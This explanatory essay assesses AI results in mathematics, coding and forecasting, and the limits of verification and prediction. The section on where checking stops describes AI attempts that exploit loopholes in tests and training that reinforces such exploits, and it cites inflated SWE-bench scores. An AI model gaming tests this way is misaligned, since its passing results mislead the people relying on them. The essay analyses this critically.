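On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI puts the average computing use at roughly the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service.

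*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. In August, OpenAI had published ten results without saying how many attempts had failed, which eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticised. The successes alone would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

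OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October problems. Human readers have to check the rest, and mistakes appeared quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

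Even when a company has an interest in the result, a Lean proof is unusually good evidence because anyone can download it and rerun the check. Leech and colleagues point to a check that somebody has already repeated for one of the most striking October results, which narrows down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so it is unlikely to differ in meaning from the claimed result. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures for failed attempts, cost and human help this way.

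Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem, and this has caused trouble with larger proofs. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The company said the model took 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

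In November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted another proof, which puts Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, on a rigorous footing. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the committee compared the Lean formalisation with the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A correct result can therefore come well before anyone can explain it.

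### Algorithms and faster code

Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for two *n* by *n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered it to about 2.37. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims 2.25. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.25 means about 1 billion operations, compared with 3 billion for the 2024 record and 1,000 billion for the textbook method.

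On 24 November OpenAI went further and claimed that no method can have a lower exponent. If this is right, 2.25 is an exact limit, and no such limit is yet known for chess. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reacts to the claim without checking it, and says he had expected any proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be extremely hard.

The Lean version covers only a narrower claim about methods that never divide, and nobody had announced an independent review by late November, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim. Even if the proof is correct, it does not provide a faster program,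 because an exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, and a method with a better exponent can be slower at every size that anyone uses.

Improvements at a fixed size are easier to confirm. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Anyone can confirm the result by working through the algebra. DeepMind also reports improvements to circuits in Google's chips, but outsiders can check less of that work.

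Anthropic regularly tests how much faster a model can make code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Three successive fourfold improvements would make it 64 times faster, slightly more than Mythos Preview achieved, though later improvements are usually harder to find. The model therefore beats a day's work by one skilled person, but the test doesn't compare it with what the best specialists could achieve in a month.

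Genewein and colleagues list larger software projects. One was an AI-run translation of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Translations like this suit checking because the new program should do what the old one does. They also cite OpenAI's report of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. A working attack proves that such a flaw is real.

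### What undecidability rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it stops or runs forever. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) applies the idea to AI.

Suppose a system A examines programs and answers "stops", "doesn't stop" or "don't know", and that it always finishes and never gives a wrong answer. A program G runs A on G itself, then runs forever if A answers "stops" and stops at once if A answers anything else. The answer "stops" would therefore be wrong, so A can't give it, and G does stop. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this argument and know that G stops, which A cannot report. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once.

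This result depends on a very strict definition of "human-level", under which a system fails if people can provably solve even one case that it never solves. A chess engine that beats many grandmasters might still fail by this standard if it misjudged a single fortress position. G is also built specifically to defeat A, and another system may handle it easily. The theorem does not show that people outperform AI on the programs they actually write, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning escapes such limits in general.

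Practical checkers deal with undecidability by sometimes returning "unknown", and a programmer can then rewrite the code in a form that the checker can handle. Lean's task is even easier because it does not have to decide whether a statement is true. It only checks a supplied proof, which takes a finite number of steps. The search for a proof is not guaranteed to end, and after a year it may need another day, or there may be no proof to find.

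### Where checking stops

Suppose a programmer wants code that sorts a list of names, and tests only that the output is in alphabetical order. A program that returns an empty list passes. A second test can require every name to be present, but Danish users will also expect Østergaard to come after Zimmermann, a requirement that perhaps nobody wrote down. Repeated attempts make such gaps more dangerous. If one attempt in a thousand exploits a loophole, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts will exploit it, and training on whatever passes then makes the exploit more common.

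SWE-bench gives models real bug reports and accepts any repair that passes the project's tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that weak tests and leaked solutions had inflated published success rates severalfold.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom explained that the model had found solutions in published papers he had not known about, which was useful as a literature search.

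No program can check whether a problem was worth solving. Epoch AI ranked the open problems in another of its collections by asking mathematicians how significant they were (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Mathematicians also want proofs that they can learn from. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out.

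Open-ended research depends on such judgements throughout. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects ended similarly. Two projects are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be strict judges of another answer. Still, the agents succeeded at the engineering, which can be checked by running the code, but fell short where someone had to judge whether the experiments answered the question.

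## Chance and the limits of prediction

Unlike a proof, which can be checked as soon as it is written, a forecast can be checked only after the outcome is known, and even the best possible forecast can favor an outcome that doesn't happen. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that a new bridge will open on time, the right forecast is 70%, and about three in ten such bridges will open late.

### The error that remains

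A 70% forecast that the bridge will open on time has a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09 if the bridge does and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, the lowest possible expected score for an event with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), and forecasting *q* instead of *p* adds (*q* − *p*)². An 80% forecast for the bridge has an expected score of 0.22.

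The same split applies to grades, temperatures and anything else scored by squared error. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, write it as

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

If a thousand children have identical records but different school grades, the best single prediction for all of them is their average grade. Irreducible error is the variance of outcomes around such averages, and learning error is the average squared difference between the forecaster's predictions and the true averages. Better methods and more examples can reduce learning error but not irreducible error.

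New information can lower the irreducible error, as in the company test, by separating cases that used to look identical. If engineers' reports show that half of the bridges have a 90% chance of opening on time and the other half 50%, the lowest expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. So irreducible error doesn't require the world to be random. A tossed coin under a cup has already landed, but anyone who can't see it can expect a score of 0.25 at best.

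### What a Brier score contains

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and it is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the events.

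Suppose half of the events have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.7, so 80% happen overall. Over many events, three forecasters would get these scores:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Says 0.9 or 0.7, correctly | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Tells the groups apart but says 1.0 or 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

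The last forecaster knows which events are more likely, but exaggerating cancels the whole benefit of that knowledge. The perfect forecaster leads by only 0.01, and over 100 independent events she would still have about a one in ten chance of scoring worse than the forecaster who always says 0.8.

Social scientists often report R² instead, which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for predicting every outcome exactly. The perfect forecaster's R² is 1 − 0.15/0.16, or about 0.06. So a forecaster can have a very low R² and still have no room to improve.

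Scores on different sets of events are not comparable either. If only 1% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 1% scores about 0.01 with no skill beyond knowing the base rate. A tournament between AI and human forecasters therefore has to give both the same questions.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have a similar way to take apart expert judgement, called the lens model. Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' university grades from test scores, school marks and references. Researchers fit two linear formulas to these cues. One predicts the students' actual grades, and the other predicts what the officer will say. The lens model equation is

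achievement = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

- Achievement is the correlation between her judgements and the actual grades.
- *R*ₑ is predictability, the correlation between the actual grades and the formula fitted to them.
- *R*ₛ is consistency, the correlation between her judgements and the formula fitted to her.
- *G* is knowledge, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if she weighs the cues roughly as she should.
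- *C* is unmodelled agreement, the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive if, for example, she picks up a revealing remark in a reference that the researchers didn't code.

With *C* at zero, predictability of 0.6, knowledge of 0.9 and consistency of 0.8 give an achievement of 0.43. If the university replaces her with the formula fitted to her own judgements, consistency becomes 1 and achievement rises to 0.54. The formula adds no information and improves on her only by removing the variation that makes her mark the same file differently on different days. Perfect weights would raise achievement to 0.6, the most that any linear formula can reach with these cues.

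The officer can still beat her formula if she notices enough that it leaves out. If *C* were 0.3, her achievement would be 0.58.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) averaged results from 259 judgement tasks, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. Mean achievement, the correlation between judgements and outcomes, was 0.55, while formulas fitted to the judges reached 0.64. Knowledge and consistency were both about 0.8. Unmodelled agreement averaged only 0.05, so people seldom gained much from cues outside the formula.

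Formulas fitted to real outcomes also do well. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians and other experts with mechanical prediction of health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The remaining studies found little difference.

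Experience doesn't reliably make judgments more accurate. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) examined 49 tasks without feedback. The average correlation between judgments and actual outcomes was 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students, though the two groups often did different tasks. Accuracy varied far more by field. In one study, forecasters predicted the next day's maximum temperature, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual temperature. In another, psychologists and case managers tried to predict which of 33 prison inmates would be violent, and the correlation was −0.01.

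In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, mean predictability was 0.79, well above the judges' 0.55, but this gap probably overstates the headroom. Researchers usually fit the outcome formula to the same cases on which they measure it, which inflates its measured accuracy, especially when there are many cues and few cases. Kaufmann and colleagues report a predictability of 0.80 for the psychology tasks given to experts. Three of those four tasks had 17 to 19 cues and only 33 or 40 cases. A regression on 19 cues of pure noise would typically reach a correlation of about 0.7 with the outcomes of 40 patients, so most of that apparent predictability could come from overfitting. The consistency result is more reliable, and it is enough to show that the average judge is below the ceiling, though the best judges or teams may be much closer to it.

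### Weather

A weather forecast starts from slightly wrong measurements of the atmosphere, and the errors grow. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in their early computer model doubled every five days. If the doubling time were constant, halving the initial error would always add five days to the forecast, and there would be no final limit. But in 1969 Edward Lorenz proposed that errors at smaller scales grow faster. If the first halving adds five days, the next two and a half, and so on, then all the halvings together can never add more than ten. The butterfly effect, in its strict sense, is this finite limit that remains however small the initial error. More detailed physical models have since given a limit of about 17 days in the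 middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

Current AI weather models are neural networks that learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather. They predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next one. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), these models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing, but they do poorly on unprecedented extremes. One such model, Pangu-Weather, gives useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns up to 9.3 days ahead. This is well short of the classical limit of two weeks, so AI models did not have to break that limit to beat the older ones.

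To test the limit itself, Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, another AI model, on weather from 2020. They repeatedly made small changes to each forecast's starting conditions to bring it closer to what had happened. At day ten, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than the originals. A smaller set, adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, kept some skill until day 33 and the level of skill forecasters usually call useful until day 27.5.

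Nobody can forecast this way, because the adjustments use the future weather being forecast. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting conditions exist, but leave open whether anyone could find them in real time. The adjustments also partly compensate for GraphCast's faults. When the researchers gave Pangu-Weather the same starting conditions, its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

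AI weather models don't show the butterfly effect, so their long forecasts may not reveal how long the real atmosphere stays predictable. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may matter less to large weather systems than Lorenz thought. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a simple artificial system with slow and fast variables. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Training on the full data produced something like the effect, but made forecasts of the slow variables about seven times worse.

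Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. When the researchers ran its one-hour version instead of the 24-hour version, small errors grew much faster and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, down from 9.3. Part of the drop may come from chaining 24 times as many steps. In either case the extra detail increased learning error. It could not have increased irreducible error, since a perfect reasoner can ignore details that don't help. The two-week limit remains a reasonable estimate based on physical models, but the AI experiments have neither confirmed nor refuted it.

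### Life outcomes

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the underlying study, which followed over 4,000 families from the child's birth. The teams had 12,942 survey answers from before the child turned ten, and the real outcomes for half the families. The best R² for grades was 0.19. Across the six outcomes, the winners did only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables that an expert chose.

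To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The lead interviewer didn't know the child's grades or the prediction, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards a convenient explanation.

Some causes arose too late for any survey at age nine to record. Charles (the names are pseudonyms) had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but got 1.75 in the term being predicted, when he was attending online school from the basement and playing video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. Other causes were already present at age nine but missing from the data. Lola was predicted to get 3.04 but got 3.75, helped by grandparents and an elderly neighbour who looked after her before school. Hennessey had answered that she was "not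 very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but this didn't capture the physical fights and calls to the police at home.

These explanations come after the event, and 40 families cannot show how much of the error each kind of cause produces, though the explanations do make it clearer what would help. Asking about neighbours or offering more answer options could lower irreducible error, but a model would then have more to learn from the same number of children. With only 1,000 features, a linear model that includes every pair of them has 500,500 parameters, and the teams had 2,121 children to estimate them from. Data on more children would reduce learning error but would not make it possible to predict events such as someone moving into the basement.

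Grades might have been unusually hard to predict, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. At the median, a regression on the single best feature came within 0.01 of the selected model's R².

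A few outcomes were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes change slowly or follow closely from earlier measurements. For height, a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well as the selected model.

Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half the sample and have not tried newer methods, such as neural networks pretrained on many other tables of data. They also point to a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a much larger government register, mostly because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children.

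### Hit songs

Matthew Salganik, who also led the Challenge, had earlier studied cultural success with Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. In their Music Lab experiments, published in 2006, over 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked. Some visitors could not see what others had downloaded. The rest were randomly divided among eight "worlds", where they could see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

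The independent visitors' downloads measured each song's appeal. The most appealing songs rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the least appealing rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. One song ranked 26th for appeal came first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the counts. A more prominent ranking increased both that share and the differences between worlds.

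Early downloads, which were partly luck, attracted more downloads. Suppose a song wins 1% of downloads in three worlds and 9% in a fourth. Someone who knows everything about the song, but not which world she is in, can do no better than predict the average, 3%, which is wrong in all four. Early download counts would help her, so the irreducible error is lower a week after release than the day before release.

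Making a hit is also easier than predicting one. Salganik and Watts later showed visitors a false ranking with the least popular songs at the top. For most songs, the false popularity partly became real, although the very best songs eventually recovered. A record company that controls what listeners see can therefore produce hits more reliably than the limit on prediction suggests.

### Telling a floor from a failure of method

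Apart from sampling error, a model's measured error sets only an upper limit on irreducible error, which may be lower by an unknown amount. The direct test is to compare the outcomes of cases that are identical in everything recorded. This works for coin tosses but not for the Challenge, where no two children had the same 12,942 answers.

The Music Lab ran the same market eight times, so the differences between the runs are much better evidence of irreducible error than any number of failed models would be. Researchers can't repeat a person's childhood in this way. Meteorologists can rerun a simulated atmosphere, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

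Similar scores from many good models don't show that the remaining error is irreducible, because the models may all miss the same pattern. Suppose an event happens exactly when one of two conditions holds but not both, and each condition is independently present half the time. Knowing only one of the conditions doesn't help predict the event, so every model that merely adds up their separate effects will forecast 50% and have a squared error of 0.25. These models would all agree, even though the irreducible error is zero because the two conditions together determine whether the event happens.

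Real models also share blind spots. The Challenge teams all used the same survey, which lacked data on neighbours, had coarse answer options and covered few children. AI weather models with very different designs all fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. A limit estimated for one method also may not apply to another. One older estimate held that forecasting from past data would require 10³⁰ years of records, but it assumed that forecasters would search those records for the most similar weather. Neural networks instead learn general patterns and can forecast from about 40 years of data.

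People have sometimes inferred from human failure that a task is impossible. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that long-term political forecasting was impossible. They based this on a long study in which experts forecast political events no better than newspaper readers. Tournaments have since found people who are clearly better than others at forecasting up to about a year ahead. These results don't refute Kahneman and Klein's claim, which was about longer periods, but they show why the failure of one group of experts is weak evidence that a task is impossible. Sotala also notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern theory.

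Agreement among the models would be stronger evidence if they used different data and made different assumptions. Researchers could also test their methods on simulated children whose grades follow a complicated but fully predictable rule. If the methods reached an R² of only 0.2 with 2,121 of these children, the R² of 0.19 for real grades would be little evidence about the role of chance. If they reached an R² close to 1 under many different rules, it would be much more plausible that real grades depend mainly on things the survey did not record.

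## Forecasting world events: AI against the best human forecasters

Researchers can't rerun an election the way the Music Lab reran its market for songs, so nobody has measured how accurate forecasts of world events can get. But several organisations now regularly give AI systems and skilled people the same kinds of questions and compare their scores. These comparisons can test the prediction that Narayanan and Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology*.

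### What would refute the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at geopolitical forecasting, particularly teams with simple automated tools. To refute this, an AI would have to beat such a team on geopolitical questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. Its lead would have to be too large to attribute to luck and large enough to matter to someone using the forecasts, though they set no figure for how large that is. A tie is consistent with the prediction but can't confirm it, because the prediction has no deadline and one would also expect a tie for a while if AI were on its way to surpassing the best people.

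### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are *market questions*, taken from prediction platforms. On Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents means roughly a 36% chance. Other platforms, such as Metaculus, collect probability forecasts without trading, and ForecastBench treats the crowd's forecast as the market price. Forecasters see the market price from ten days before their answers are due.

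The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and current AI systems answer newer ones, so ForecastBench has to adjust scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price is 60%, a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, her adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. Lower scores are better, and zero means she did as well as the market. Dataset questions have no price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

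In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and combines them with another model. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the measured one would occur 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the probability was about 15%.

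AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, because many concern one-off events and looking up data helps less. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time the institute had seen an AI do so. But the institute warns that the results are more consistent with parity than outperformance, since the margins of error overlap substantially, and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

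In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recomputed the market scores as of 11 August from the benchmark's public code and data. Higher scores on the published index are better.

| Forecasts on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Ten-day-old price that forecasters see | 70.9 |
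| ForecastBench's own baseline models, given the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |
| Saying 50% every time | 50 |

Cassi's squared error is 0.005 lower than the superforecasters', but each score has a margin of error of about ±0.017. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 settled market questions, so the test could miss a real difference in either direction.

### Good Judgment's objections

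In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the finding. Its first objection was that the AI systems keep improving but are still compared with a human baseline of forecasts that 39 people made once, in July 2024.

This matters less than it might seem, because ForecastBench compares each side with market prices at the time of its forecasts. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had unusually easy or hard questions, and found that correcting for this barely changed their score. But the correction can't show how well superforecasters would do today, with two more years of practice and AI tools.

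The second complaint is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which provides some of the benefit of a team because individual errors partly cancel. But it leaves out the discussion, which matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

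Good Judgment also says that some market questions are data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. These weaken the claim that market questions test judgement about novel events.

Its most serious objection is that models may be copying the market prices in their prompts. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The table suggests that ordinary models get most of their accuracy from the price. Without it, ForecastBench's baseline models hardly improve on saying 50% every time, and with it they still do worse than if they had repeated the price. But the superforecasters saw the prices as well, and some of their written explanations refer to them. Copying alone would score about 71, so it can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6.

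It is less clear whether anyone reliably beats the market. Dominus tested 527 entries and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 did worse than the market and none did better. He says these entries lost to the price forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the newer price from the due date, which is harder to beat. When tested on their own, both Cassi and the superforecasters beat this newer price by more than chance would easily explain. Dominus thinks it is fair to test these two separately because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but Cassi's system drew attention because it led the ranking on largely the same questions, so its result probably includes some luck.

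Good Judgment's own evidence includes a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. Good Judgment reports that an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market trackers, while superforecasters beat both. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, their squared error was only 0.0064 lower than the market's. Had there been no cut, it would have been 0.15 higher, enough to cancel 24 such successes. Good Judgment says its forecasters beat the market on these decisions consistently, which would be much better evidence than a single meeting.

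Good Judgment would lose business if clients thought a cheap AI was just as accurate. Firms such as Cassi, FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen have the opposite interest. That is a good reason to prefer results from tournaments that neither side controls.

### Two contests on one platform

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs two contests that gave different results for the same summer.

The first is the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans came first and second and an AI came third. In the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September, AIs came first, second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. His bot finished ahead of four start-ups that had together raised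 over $15 million.

The top rankings were not very stable. On 20 August, the leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had humans in second and third place. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks the two are close.

In the second contest, FutureEval, ten Pro Forecasters selected by Metaculus compete against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the Pros had won by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the points are 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. If one side gives that outcome a 50% chance, the other leads by 20 points if it gives 61%, and by 0.26 points if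 it gives 50.1%.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The earlier intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer interval is approximate, based on the reported p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The summer gap is the smallest so far, but its interval is wider than in spring and includes a clear lead for either side, so the result can't show whether the bots have stopped improving. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027.

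The Pros still look stronger than the bots as individuals. They took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A bot team's performance also depends a lot on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by about 12 points.

The contests can disagree partly because they have different human baselines. Cup entrants choose to take part and are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and many hardly participate. A simple bot that Metaculus entered in the spring Cup finished 33rd out of 1,130, but it was also 33rd among the 54 people who had answered over three quarters of the questions (*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026)). Metaculus picks FutureEval's Pros by hand and scores them as a team, which makes them a harder test and more like the trained teams in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

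The scoring differs too. The Cup rewards forecasters who stay closest to the right answer for longest, so a bot that rereads the news every hour has an advantage over a person who checks once a week. The normal FutureEval tournaments don't require updates (Metaculus, 2026). Frequent updates would be useful to a client who needs current forecasts, but a human team with a simple news alert might get much of the same benefit.

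Finally, the Cup ranks individuals on about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who finishes first. FutureEval averages over ten forecasters on each side and reports the gap between the two sides.

AI has caught up with strong human forecasters on short-range questions, after being well behind a year earlier, but no test has yet shown it clearly ahead of a good team. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but "now-falsified" is premature for forecasting.

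### How much room is left

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander estimates a roughly 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters rather than level off near them.

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in his newsletter AGI Friday, Daniel Reeves says he expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. He bases this on *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study he wrote with colleagues, which compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets did only slightly better. Reeves concludes that most predictions resemble forecasting next month's weather, where a simple rule captures most of what anyone can know and more intelligence adds little.

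Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that the gains look small partly because of how the study measured them. The markets reduced the typical error by about 3% for sport and 6% for films. For football, however, switching from the simple model to the market improved forecasts about half as much as learning which teams were playing and how good they were. Leagues also try to keep matches unpredictable by capping salaries and sharing out new talent.

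The 2010 study had already addressed this objection by looking separately at football games between mismatched teams. The best market's advantage was still small in those games, with a typical error of 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a model that used each team's record of wins and losses.

Alexander's better argument compares geopolitics with sport. In sport, the markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than the score from always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, the Pros' score is about 0.13 better. Geopolitical questions are evidently more predictable than football, so the sports results can't be used to set a limit on how accurately they can be forecast.

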